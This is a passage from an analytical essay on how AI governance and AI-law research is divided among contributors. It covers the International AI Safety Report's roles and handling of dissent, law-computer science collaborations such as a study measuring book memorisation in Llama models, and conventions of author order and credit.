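The survey's neutrality helped it attract authors with opposing views on licensing. They include Anderljung, Fist, Hooker and Trager, who had signed the 2023 licensing proposal; Neel Guha, who had led a critique of licensing; and two employees of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models anyone can download. Some of them would probably not have signed a paper that said whether governments should license models or who should be allowed to download them. The no-endorsement clause, which covers everyone except Reuel and Bucknall, also helped.

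Dividing the work becomes a problem when two aims conflict. Auditors want deeper access to models because tests made from outside can mislead them, but deeper access may also make models easier to steal. Researchers have shown that the scores a language model assigns to possible next words are enough to work out one of its internal dimensions, though nobody knows how serious a threat this is in practice. The survey has one cell on widening access and another on preventing theft, and leaves the balance to "careful management". It describes the problem well but gives legislators no answer on how much access auditors should get.

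Hardware monitoring raises a similar difficulty. A chip that reports its own workload could show a regulator that a company is training a very large model, but it could also let a government spy on people who use such hardware for legitimate purposes. Reuel and colleagues warn of this and still include research on the mechanism, which is consistent with their rule. A funder might reasonably ask whether the warning is a reason to withhold funding.

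Choosing which problems to include also involves judgement, even if the authors never state it. The survey has ten areas on security and only one on measuring how deployed systems affect people. These numbers depend partly on where the authors drew the boundaries, but they also follow from the proposals the authors started with. A survey that started with complaints about biased hiring software would look different.

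The authors know that a catalogue of technical tasks can mislead, and they warn against techno-solutionism, which means relying only on technical fixes for problems that are complex and often concern values. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems. They write that solving everything in the paper would not solve AI governance, and that some questions, such as which countries take part in international decisions, need mainly non-technical answers. The warning is sound, but specialists may never see it, because it appears in the introduction and briefly in the policy brief, while the reader guide encourages them to go straight to their own cells.

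### The International AI Safety Report: dividing people by role

An expert assessment has to state what the evidence supports, so it cannot avoid disagreement by listing only what nobody knows. Governments that commission an assessment also want a part in the process. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, therefore gives its contributors different roles. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is also an author of the survey. An interim report appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

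*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) list all their contributors by role. The figures below are counts from those lists.

| Role | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | Oversees the report and makes the final decisions |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 | 32 | Nominees of governments and international bodies, who comment on drafts |
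| Writers, including their leaders | 30 | 33 | Draft and revise the text |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 | Prominent researchers, chosen by the chair, who advise and review |
| Advisers to the chair | none | 2 | Helped with planning |
| All of the above | 96 | 92 | |
| Civil society reviewers | 19 organisations | 30 organisations | Comment on drafts |
| Industry reviewers | 14 organisations | 18 organisations | Comment on drafts |
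| Informal reviewers | no separate list | 71 people | Comment on drafts |

The panel shrank by one because the United States had a nominee in 2025 but has none in 2026. The writing team has more levels than before. In 2025, 28 writers worked under a scientific lead and a lead writer. The 2026 edition has two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other writers. Bucknall, who co-led the survey, was one of the chapter leads.

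Reviews in 2026 had two stages. Outside specialists read early drafts of the sections. The writers then combined these into one draft for the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

### Who has the last word, and what happens to dissent

Before the writing began, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules for the interim report and the first full edition. The chair decides on the scope, the writers and the content, including the final wording. Panel members advise him. The chair and the secretariat, which handles administration, try to build consensus on the panel, and if they fail, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK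 government (2025) confirms that the first full edition followed these rules.

A government can therefore record an objection but cannot block a sentence. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives it more diplomatic weight but makes it slower to produce. Bengio's team finished the interim report about six months after the summit.

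The chair remained in charge of the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the writing team, under the chair, had full discretion over the content. Two of the writers described the practice in a podcast transcribed in StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026). Stephen Clare, a lead writer, said that Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, contracted the writers and that staff at the UK AI Security Institute coordinated the work. Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, said that writers had to act on comments from the report's own chairs and advisers, but not on those from industry or governments. He said that one prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph but could not get it changed. He did not name the organisation or describe the paragraph, so listeners can't judge whether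 the complaint had merit.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, was written without companies. In it, the chair explains that he excluded them to avoid conflicts of interest, but invites them to send evidence for the next edition because they do much of the research on AI risks. He later reconciled these aims by making them reviewers. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by contrast, had included company staff among its authors.

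The interim report also contains the clearest example of recorded dissent, a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee. He thought the tone was so negative that readers might believe the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission, and asked for more on education, democratic processes and the information people receive.

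The two full editions list no such page in their contents. Panel members may have had fewer objections, or may have decided not to publish them. Disagreements among experts appear in the text instead, since the rules require authors to say where specialists disagree and why. In the first full edition, the contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Every edition also has a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair.

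### Topics inside the roles

The Safety Report also divided its writing by subject. According to MIT Media Lab's *International AI Safety Report*, Tobin South led the two sections on privacy in the 2025 edition and Shayne Longpre led the one on copyright. Ali reports in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, led the section on models that anyone can download. He based it on a workshop held at his centre and argued for judging such models by how much risk they add beyond existing technology. The 2025 edition lists Elizabeth Seger as a "generalist writer", which implies that most of the others contributed as specialists.

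Specialists brought their own arguments to the assessment, much as they seem to have done in the survey. The two projects differed in how they handled the draft afterwards. In the survey, authors and outside experts commented on the grid and the problems, and two lead authors kept the text coherent. In the assessment, several groups of people who had not written a section reviewed it, including some who had reasons to dislike it. This should make a biased section less likely to remain, but neither project has published its drafts, so outsiders cannot compare what the reviews changed.

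Dividing the work by role also allows contributions from people who could hardly be co-authors. An official can comment on a draft on behalf of a ministry without being responsible for the draft's conclusions. Kapoor thought the report's value lay in showing consensus among people with "wildly different opinions", and found even a map of their disagreements useful because it shows where more research is needed.

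The drawback is that the project depends on one person, the chair, who appoints the writers and the senior advisers. The panel is the only group inside the project that others choose. Wide reviewing cannot fully correct for this, because the chair also decides which comments to take into account.

A single person with authority can, however, act quickly. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note under his own title rather than reopen a text that 96 people had helped to produce. In it he said that readers should read the risk assessments knowing that AI had since become more capable. When a survey is organised by topic, its contributors can instead revise the cell that has gone out of date.

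### Disputes over coverage

Seoighe's second objection had some effect. In January 2025 he told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) that the team had addressed the human rights concern in later versions, and that Susan Leavy, an Irish AI ethicist, had joined the core writing group, though the report lists her as a senior adviser. He now sounded less critical of the tone, and explained that the job had been to ask what could go wrong.

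The first full edition had 13 sections on particular risks, including bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration, the environment, and the gap between countries in AI research. Bengio had promised in the interim report to say more about the environment and unequal access to AI's benefits.

The 2026 edition has eight such sections. The one on risks to human autonomy is new, but the six subjects just named no longer have their own sections. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower scope leaves out topics such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They now concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems. Bengio gives two reasons in his foreword: careful analysis is especially useful in this area because uncertainty is high, and a narrower report complements other efforts, including a new scientific panel at the United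 Nations.

Dividing the work by topic probably made the cut easier, since the editors could remove whole sections without rewriting the rest. South, who had led the privacy sections, became an informal reviewer. But readers can't compare the editions to see how privacy risks changed between 2025 and 2026, and such comparisons are one of the main benefits of a regular report.

Some critics had wanted two separate reports from the beginning. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), credited the British-led project with achieving a lot in a short time, but found its scope narrow, its set of participants limited and its mandate short. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which published the same analysis, recommended that a separate body continue annual assessments of advanced AI, led by independent scientists,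 while the United Nations ran its own process. It thought one organisation trying to produce both would put the scientific report's speed and focus at risk. It also asked for wider international participation and a permanent home.

By 2026 there were two reports, which answers part of this criticism. Omitting those subjects is fair only as long as the United Nations panel covers them well. There was still no permanent home in February 2026, when the secretariat remained with the British institute and Mila.

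Members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence affirm in the disclaimer to its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that they broadly agree with the findings, though none has to endorse every point. Contributors to the Safety Report make no such statement, and policymakers cannot tell how many of the 92 people named in the 2026 edition accept a particular finding.

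## How small teams of lawyers and computer scientists share the work

A contributor to the International AI Safety Report could write about privacy without understanding the section on copyright. Teams of two to ten people can seldom divide a paper this way, because the legal conclusion usually rests on a measurement, and the measurement is only worth making if it answers a legal question. The lawyer has to know what a percentage in the results means, and the computer scientist has to know what a court could do with it.

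### Agreeing on a question

Bestavros, Dogan, Ohm and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide*, collected advice from academics who work across the two fields. They recommend defining the subject precisely and starting small, perhaps with a policy paper or a commentary. They also warn that collaborations rarely produce work that is new in both fields. Often one partner merely informs the other, as when a computer scientist makes sure that a law article describes the technology correctly, or a lawyer explains a privacy rule so that a computer scientist can build a tool that complies with it.

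*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) concerns the dozens of American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train language models. Authors who sue tend to describe a model as a giant copying machine that stores their books, while developers reply that it contains only statistical correlations. Computer scientists had measured how much of its training data a model memorises, but they mostly reported averages over a whole dataset, which don't show whether it memorised a particular book. A copyright claim depends on whether somebody copied a particular work, so the team measured memorisation one book at a time.

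In *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Henderson, Li and colleagues reviewed American cases on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and ran experiments in which models reproduced protected text. The six authors, all at Stanford, covered only American law, partly because that was the law they knew. They studied what models produce and left open whether a trained model is itself a copy. Two of them, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Percy Liang, later co-wrote the 2025 paper, which addresses that question.

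Three of the 2025 paper's nine authors did most of the work. According to its contribution note, the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper conceived the project, wrote the code, and designed and ran the experiments. Lemley and Amy Cyphert, also a legal scholar, led the legal analysis with Cooper's support. These three drafted the text. The other six gave feedback, compiled information about the books, or supplied computers and data.

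### Measuring memorisation one book at a time

Cooper and colleagues take a passage of 100 tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability *p* that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so *p* is the product of 50 such probabilities:

*p* = P(*t*₅₁ | *t*₁…*t*₅₀) × P(*t*₅₂ | *t*₁…*t*₅₁) × … × P(*t*₁₀₀ | *t*₁…*t*₉₉)

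If the model gave each of the 50 correct tokens a 90 per cent chance, *p* would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The team counts a passage as memorised when *p* is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires a chance of roughly 87 per cent per token. They then move ten characters along and repeat the calculation, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one 50-token continuation whose *p* is above a chosen threshold.

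They tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. The table compares coverage of the first Harry Potter novel with that of *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, was suing Meta.

| Model | Harry Potter, *p* ≥ 1% | Harry Potter, *p* ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
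| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorised very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Averages had hidden this, because the model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3.

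A high *p* could in principle result from good guessing, so the team repeated the test where memorisation was impossible. They used novels published after the Llama models were trained, and a Microsoft model, Phi 4, that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage crossed the threshold. In one of the new novels, the most likely passage fell short by 13 orders of magnitude.

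Finally, they gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using a method that always follows the most likely path. Because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading each time. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 means identical.

### How the results changed the legal argument

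Lemley had expected models to reproduce one or two per cent of a book, according to *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* (2025), an Understanding AI newsletter article about an early version of the work. If models reproduced that little, a developer could plausibly call memorisation a rare fault.

The results provided evidence for an argument that had been largely theoretical. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper, a computer scientist, and Grimmelmann, a law professor, had argued that a model that has memorised a text is a "copy" of it under copyright law. Henderson and colleagues had imagined an extreme case in which a model could reproduce a whole book word for word, and asked how offering that model would differ from handing out the book. Two years later, experiments came close to producing this case, though the model still needed to be given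 the first few words.

If a model is a copy of the novel, then everyone who distributes the model may be distributing the novel. Cooper and colleagues suppose, conservatively, that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, which a court could treat as a million infringing distributions. A court might also order the model destroyed. Developers who keep their models on their own servers face less risk of liability for distribution because they do not give anyone the copy. The team sees no good policy reason to treat openly shared models more harshly, and suggests that lawmakers might protect them, though perhaps not developers who knowingly trained in ways that increase memorisation.

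The measurements favour the developers on class actions. To sue on behalf of all authors, plaintiffs must show that members of the group share the same legal and factual questions. But whether a model contains a protected book depends on the model and the book, and can differ between two books by the same author, so each book would need its own test. The lesser-known writers who most need a class action are likely to have the weakest evidence, because the heavily memorised books are often bestsellers, whose authors can best afford to sue alone.

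A further technical result weakened one of the paper's own legal arguments. Cooper and colleagues argue that if extracting a passage takes a thousand prompts, a user who does so should bear some of the responsibility. In a footnote, they add that in newer work they often extract a nearly exact version of such passages on the first attempt, by using a different method to choose the model's words. The figure of a thousand prompts therefore applied to one way of running the model, which a lawyer reading only the probabilities could not have known.

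Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in copyright cases, and Liang co-founded three AI companies and advises two others. Readers might discount the passage on class actions because of these ties, but the variation between books that it relies on is in the published data, and the paper's claim that some models may be infringing copies goes against defendants' interests.

### Words and standards of proof

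People who write together across these fields soon find that they use the same words for different things. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) records "privacy" as a prominent example from a meeting of specialists in machine learning and law. For a computer scientist, "differential privacy" is a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about one person's data, while a lawyer takes "privacy" to cover a wide range of interests that such a guarantee may not protect. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (2024) describes similar trouble with "explainable" and "interpretable", which computer scientists themselves use inconsistently.

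The familiar word "removal" can mislead when it is applied to AI models. European law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and computer scientists have developed "machine unlearning" as a way to remove data from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find and delete one item in a model's parameters as they would in a database. "Removal" usually means training a new model on a dataset without the item, or approximating the result of doing so. Even then, the new model may produce what the developer wanted to remove. For example, a model trained without any protected picture of Spiderman may still draw something very like him by combining what it has learned from other pictures. A regulator who orders "removal" therefore can't assume that the character will disappear from the model's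 output.

The workshop report proposes glossaries and metaphors as remedies, and argues that even an imperfect metaphor helps by showing where the comparison breaks down. Bogen and colleagues sometimes drop a standard term. They avoid "exact unlearning", for example, because an outsider could take it to mean that the method unlearns anything perfectly. They also explain elementary points that specialists would normally skip. Their paper had 37 authors, but a team of three has to do the same work with fewer people to notice an ambiguity.

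Lawyers and computer scientists also have different standards of proof, and a glossary cannot resolve that difference. McGregor and Thompson (2025), in *Calibrating collaboration*, interviewed a legal scholar who pointed out that the degree of confidence a court needs may differ from the degree that research in another field can provide. In the copyright paper, a probability of 0.1 per cent is very strong evidence that a passage is inside the model, since chance would almost never produce 50 matching tokens, but it is weak evidence that ordinary users will ever see the passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore defend the threshold as a scientific one and say that copyright law may need another. If they had reported only that the model "memorised" the passage, lawyers on each side could have interpreted the word to suit their case.

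### Exchanging drafts: the ten-week experiment

In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) examined whether two people from different fields could write a usable rule together. They asked a sociology undergraduate who had studied health policy and a computer science undergraduate to write a policy requiring developers to explain the decisions of AI systems. A professor and a doctoral student from the relevant field advised each undergraduate.

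The team spent a week reading, then worked in seven weekly rounds. In each round, the policy student wrote a draft, and the computer science student tried to comply with it by producing explanations for real models that predicted, for example, heart disease or loan defaults. She also often tried to write a deliberately bad explanation that still satisfied the draft. The two discussed the result with their advisers, and the policy student revised the draft.

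A lawyer revised one requirement several times because of the word "confidence." An early draft required developers to state the confidence of each output. After the engineers mentioned confidence scores, he changed it to require that developers disclose and justify their scoring method. The engineers then asked which score he meant: the model's own estimate for a prediction, its general accuracy, or a figure from the tool that generates explanations. He replaced the word with a reference to industry best practice, but the industry had no agreed practice, so he dropped the requirement.

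A clear rule can also be a bad one. The policy student limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type to stop developers from overwhelming people with text. The computer science student couldn't fit an adequate explanation into three lines, and the limit ruled out charts. Later drafts omitted the limit, and the explanations became longer and easier to understand.

Attempts to comply with the policy also showed the policy team what it wanted from an explanation. The first explanation of a heart disease prediction named age and sex as the main factors. A later one included a chart showing how much each factor, including cholesterol, had contributed. The policy team liked it because a patient can do something about cholesterol. Nobody had written this preference into the policy, and a request for "transparency" would not have conveyed it.

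By the seventh week, the drafts specified who needed an explanation and for what purpose, and called for concrete examples of proper use and misuse. Nahar and colleagues had also concluded that developers should test whether people understand the explanations, but the week-seven draft did not require this. They never settled on one final policy.

They recommend long collaborations like this over workshops, such as the two-day meeting that began the 2018 paper on malicious uses of AI. Their experiment cannot support that comparison, because they ran no workshop and had no pair from a single field. They also had only one pair, and the people who judged the drafts had helped write them. The experiment does show that two undergraduates with good advisers could get from vague drafts to fairly specific ones in under two months. The record of how each misunderstanding came to light is more useful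 than the verdict on the final drafts, because co-authors could copy the method, in which one writes a claim and the other tries to apply it to a real system or find a way around it.

### Checking each other's work: the bankruptcy statute

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied more teams and set a task with checkable answers. They gave 15 teams, with 25 participants in all, an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to turn it into a program that advises people on their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student.

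The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and certain education debts. A correct program must assess each debt separately, because one person may have several kinds. A court can still cancel those education debts if repayment would cause "undue hardship", which judges interpret case by case, usually with a three-part test called the Brunner standard.

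| | Mixed teams (6) | Computer scientists only (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Program handled all three kinds of debt correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Team recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous | 6 | 0 |

The mixed teams did no better on the part of the statute that is supposed to be easy to program, but the numbers are too small to show that lawyers do not help. If team type made no difference and two of the 15 teams were going to succeed anyway, the most likely split would be one success in each group, with a probability of (6 × 9)/105, or 51 per cent. Even if both successes had come from mixed teams, chance would produce that result one time in seven, so no split of two successes could have shown whether lawyers help. The difference in the second row is much harder to attribute to chance, which would divide the teams that way once in 5,005 cases. It is also less surprising, because law schools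 train students to notice such phrases.

The teams of computer scientists failed because they thought the text was self-explanatory. Several concluded that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan, and wrote that rule into their programs. Some found the Brunner standard online and ignored it.

In the mixed teams, the law students generally understood the statute, and the errors arose when they explained it to their partners. The partners misunderstood spoken instructions, so five of the six teams wrote an outline or drew a flowchart. Many of these were incomplete. One flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, omitting the questions about child support and student loans. The computer scientists treated the documents as final. When one law student noticed that the program skipped a question, his partner pointed to the outline and said any problem must be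 there, and they didn't change the program. In half the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

The lawyers also distorted the law themselves. They assumed that a computer needs sharp categories and replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although no computer scientist had asked them to. Courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above that line, so the programs were stricter than the judges. Something similar can happen in a joint paper when a lawyer simplifies a legal test to make it measurable and the co-authors, who cannot see what was left out, measure the simplified version.

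In the one successful mixed team, the law student read out passages from judgments while doing the research, and the computer scientist asked questions about them. The law student also asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote the instructions in the "if" and "else if" form that programmers use. In the successful pair of computer scientists, one doubted the other's reading of the statute and looked it up. In both teams, somebody questioned a partner's understanding before the program was finished. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the failures of the other teams, in which each partner accepted what the other said.

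Escher and colleagues worked with students who had just met, and they caution against applying the results to well-funded companies with long projects. Co-authors of a paper have months to work together, and many already know each other. Anyone on the student teams could test the program by entering a made-up debtor, though they mostly didn't. Co-authors have no similar test to reveal a wrong sentence about a statute.

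### Does the team need someone fluent in both fields?

Common advice is to find a translator, someone who knows both fields and can explain each side to the other. McGregor and Thompson repeat it, citing earlier research and one of their interviewees. Their legal scholar said it was hard to work without one, when neither side knew what to ask or what was possible in the other's field. He called it "a slog" to turn a security expert's conclusions into something a court could understand.

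Cooper's part in the copyright paper also supports the advice. Cooper is a computer scientist who has held positions in a computer science group and a law school group at Stanford, and had already written about memorisation with a law professor. Cooper was therefore well placed to see that the usual averages did not answer the legal question.

The bankruptcy study, by contrast, suggests that a mixed team can succeed without a translator fluent in both fields. Escher and colleagues excluded law students who had taken university courses in computer science and computer scientists who had done graduate work in law. Members of the successful mixed team still learned enough of each other's work in an afternoon to do the job. Neither member of Nahar's pair was fluent in both fields either, though they had advisers to consult.

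A translator can do harm if the others stop trying to understand. When all communication passes through the translator, nobody else can spot the translator's mistakes, just as the programmers could not tell that a flowchart was incomplete. Cooper designed, ran and analysed all the experiments in the copyright paper and also supported the legal analysis. Other computer scientists on the team gave feedback, and outsiders can check the published code, but a team with fewer technical members would have depended heavily on one person being right.

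No one has compared teams with and without a translator, so the advice to include one is plausible but untested. It probably applies best at the start, when the team chooses its question. Checking the finished argument takes at least one lawyer and one computer scientist who each know enough of the other's field to raise objections.

### Keeping a partnership going

To learn how partnerships with computer scientists last, McGregor and Thompson interviewed five people from outside computing who had recently co-written papers for leading conferences in computer security and related fields: a legal scholar, a social scientist, a journalism professor, a human rights specialist and a designer. Four of them had worked with security researchers for well over a decade.

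Most of their advice is about manners and habits. Partners should say early what each needs from the project, including the kind of publication that counts in their field, and keep discussing it as the work changes. They should learn something about the other field before the first meeting and put up with unfamiliar tools. The social scientist hated the software computer scientists use to write papers but used it anyway. The designer phrased her objections in terms her colleagues valued, asking whether a step could be more "efficient" and making clear she was not questioning their judgement on security. The human rights specialist was wary of people who mainly wanted access to her contacts and showed no interest in what she needed.

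Different expectations about funding can stop a partnership before it starts. A journalism professor hoped to work with a computer scientist, but the project fell through because a $1,000 grant, a great success in her field, was too little to satisfy his department.

She had a better experience with a funder that trained several mixed teams together in design thinking, a problem-solving method new to everyone. Because no one was the expert, people discussed the problem instead of first explaining how their own field would handle it. McGregor and Thompson recommend that other funders and institutions support such training. However, they spoke only to the non-computing members of partnerships that had worked. Researchers whose partnerships broke up may have listened just as patiently and learned the same software.

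## Author order, contribution notes and endorsement

Co-authors who discuss early what each needs from a project also have to settle whose name comes first. People in different fields interpret author order differently, and a joint paper has readers in several fields.

### What the order of names means

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. The order of the names in between is hard to interpret. Joint first authors often mark their names with an asterisk and explain it in a footnote. Economists and theoretical computer scientists mostly list names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what.

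Suppose Abbott, Chen and Young write a paper about the cost of auditing AI models and list their names alphabetically. An economist will draw no conclusion from the order, but a machine learning researcher may assume that Abbott ran the experiments and Young heads the laboratory.

Legal scholars also list authors alphabetically, but the convention is weak. *The Small and Diversifying Network of Legal Scholars*, which covers 100 law reviews (the mostly student-edited journals in which American law professors publish), reports alphabetical order on 65 per cent of co-authored articles. Ginsburg and Miles (2011), in *Empiricism and the Rising Incidence of Coauthorship in Law*, looked only at the top fifteen reviews between 2000 and 2010 and found it on 84 per cent of co-authored main articles. Both figures make the convention look stronger than it is, because most of these articles have two authors,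 and a pair that ignores the alphabet will still land in alphabetical order half the time. If every article had two authors, the figures would imply that only about 30 per cent of teams in the first study, and 68 per cent in the second, had used alphabetical order on purpose.

Articles that analysed new data were about eight percentage points more likely to list authors out of alphabetical order. Ginsburg and Miles suggest that people with scarce statistical skills can bargain for a better place in the order. Economists supply many of these skills, but their own field lists authors alphabetically, so they probably didn't introduce the non-alphabetical ordering out of habit. Authors may also have shared the work less equally on these articles and wanted the order to reflect that.

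Being listed first matters in law because citations traditionally name only the first author when an article has three or more, followed by "et al.", whereas they name both when it has two. In 2020 some student-edited law reviews began naming every author, partly because editors feared that junior, female and minority scholars were seldom listed first. The evidence for that is mixed. On articles with more than two authors, women were 26.2 per cent of all authors and 24.5 per cent of first authors, while members of racial minorities were slightly more common among first authors than among all authors.

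### Why law articles have so few authors

Law professors still mostly write alone, though less than they used to. *The Small and Diversifying Network of Legal Scholars* reports that co-authored articles rose from roughly 5 per cent of the total in the early 1980s to over 15 per cent by 2019. The data exclude articles with more than ten authors, so they would omit *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* even if a law review had published them. The totals also imply that an article counted as co-authored only if at least two of its authors had published repeatedly in the law reviews studied. A law professor who wrote with a computer scientist new to law reviews would then appear as a solo author. The figures therefore describe lawyers writing with other lawyers and may miss much of their work with engineers.

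Ginsburg and Miles attribute the growth in co-authorship to empirical work. Few law professors are trained in statistics, so those who want to analyse data look for a co-author who is. In the top fifteen law reviews, the co-authored share of main articles rose from 15 to 23 per cent between 2000 and 2010. Empirical articles were 26 percentage points more likely than others to be co-authored, after controlling for subject, length and other features. In two law and economics journals edited by professors, where technical work is common, about half the articles had co-authors.

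By their own numbers, however, the growth in empirical articles does not explain most of the rise. These articles grew from about 5 to about 10 per cent of the total. Five more in every hundred, each 26 points more likely to have co-authors, add only about 1.3 points to the co-authored share, which rose by eight. This is a rough estimate because the effect of empirical work may have grown over the decade.

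*The Small and Diversifying Network of Legal Scholars* raises two further doubts that empirical work fully explains co-authorship in law. Co-authorship was already increasing by 1980, whereas sociologists date the revival of empirical legal research to the mid-1990s. Some of the most frequent co-authors do a great deal of empirical work, but many others do none. The legal scholar with the most co-authors in both the 2000s and the 2010s was Mark Lemley, who later helped lead the legal analysis in the paper on memorised books. If empirical work were the whole explanation, lawyers would seek partners mainly when they had something to measure, and it would be hard to explain a group like the one that wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which involved no measurement.

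### Thanking people instead of listing them

Law review articles have few authors partly by custom. For *Acknowledgments as a Window into Legal Academia* (2021), Tietz and Price collected the opening footnotes of 29,024 articles published in 183 American law reviews between 2008 and 2017. Only about 13 per cent had more than one author, but the opening footnote typically thanks research assistants, librarians, workshop audiences and colleagues who read drafts.

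Tietz and Price compare two imaginary projects. In a biochemistry laboratory, a researcher designs a study, three undergraduates run the experiments, and a professor advises and provides the equipment. All five become authors. In a law school, a professor studies a century of court decisions. A senior colleague suggests how to do the analysis, three students sort the cases, and a librarian finds rare ones. One of the students also invents the sorting scheme. The professor becomes the only author and thanks the other five in a footnote.

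These footnotes can also help an article get published. American law reviews seldom use peer review, and a list of distinguished readers suggests to the student editors that experts have checked the argument. Tietz and Price cite a 2007 survey in which about 22 per cent of student editors reported using the footnotes when choosing articles. The figure was about 55 per cent at the 25 top-ranked reviews, though only eleven editors there replied. Tietz and Price propose that authors say what they are thanking each person for, as scientists do in contribution notes.

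They included such a note in their own article. Price, a law professor, had conceived the project, and Tietz, a recent law graduate, had worked on the design and the data and shared the writing. Both had trained in the sciences, and they put Tietz first and Price last, as a laboratory would. The University of Michigan's online repository, which hosts the article, recommends a citation with Price first. That citation loses the information in the original order, but the contribution note still gives it.

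### The two main bylines

*Frontier AI Regulation* lists its 24 authors in two groups, each in alphabetical order. The first has six names, from Anderljung to Whittlestone, and the second has 18, from Avin to Wolf. Everyone in the first group did more to organise the paper than anyone in the second, but the order within each group doesn't reflect contribution. Joslyn Barnhart and Anton Korinek come second and third, ahead of Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, who did more of the writing. Markus Anderljung would come first whether the group was ordered alphabetically or by contribution, so his position alone doesn't show which convention was used.

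Reuel and colleagues ordered their names differently. They state in a footnote to the survey that Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall contributed equally and that they randomised the order of these two names. They also ask readers to cite the paper as "Reuel, Bucknall, et al.", so that citations name Bucknall as well as Reuel. They do not explain how they ordered the other 31 names, which are not alphabetical. The last three are Sanmi Koyejo and Mykel Kochenderfer, both professors at Stanford, where Reuel was based, and Robert Trager of the Oxford initiative where Bucknall worked. This looks like the machine learning custom of putting senior people last.

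A machine learning researcher can therefore read the survey's byline more or less correctly without the footnote, but would misread the 2023 paper's byline. An economist would make the opposite mistake and assume that the survey's author order doesn't reflect contribution.

### Dividing one paper among 24 people

Evaluators sometimes use a formula to divide credit among a paper's authors. According to Ginsburg and Miles, a common rule of thumb gives each of *n* authors an equal share, so a paper of quality *Q* earns each of them *Q*/*n*. Each of the 24 authors on the 2023 paper would get 4.2 per cent of the credit, and each of the 33 on the survey would get 3.0 per cent, whether they wrote most of the text or commented on a draft.

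Other rules give more to people near the front. One of them, harmonic counting, makes an author's share proportional to 1 divided by their position. The author in position *i* receives

*c*ᵢ = (1/*i*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

The sum in the second bracket is about 3.776 for 24 authors and 4.089 for 33. This rule assumes the order reflects contribution, which is false for the groups in the 2023 paper. A fairer version treats people in the same group as tied and splits the credit for their positions equally among them. The last column of the table uses this version, counting the survey's 31 other authors as a single group.

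| Paper and author | Position | Equal shares | Harmonic, in printed order | Harmonic, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal: Barnhart, one of the six leading authors | 2nd of 24 | 4.2% | 13.2% | 10.8% |
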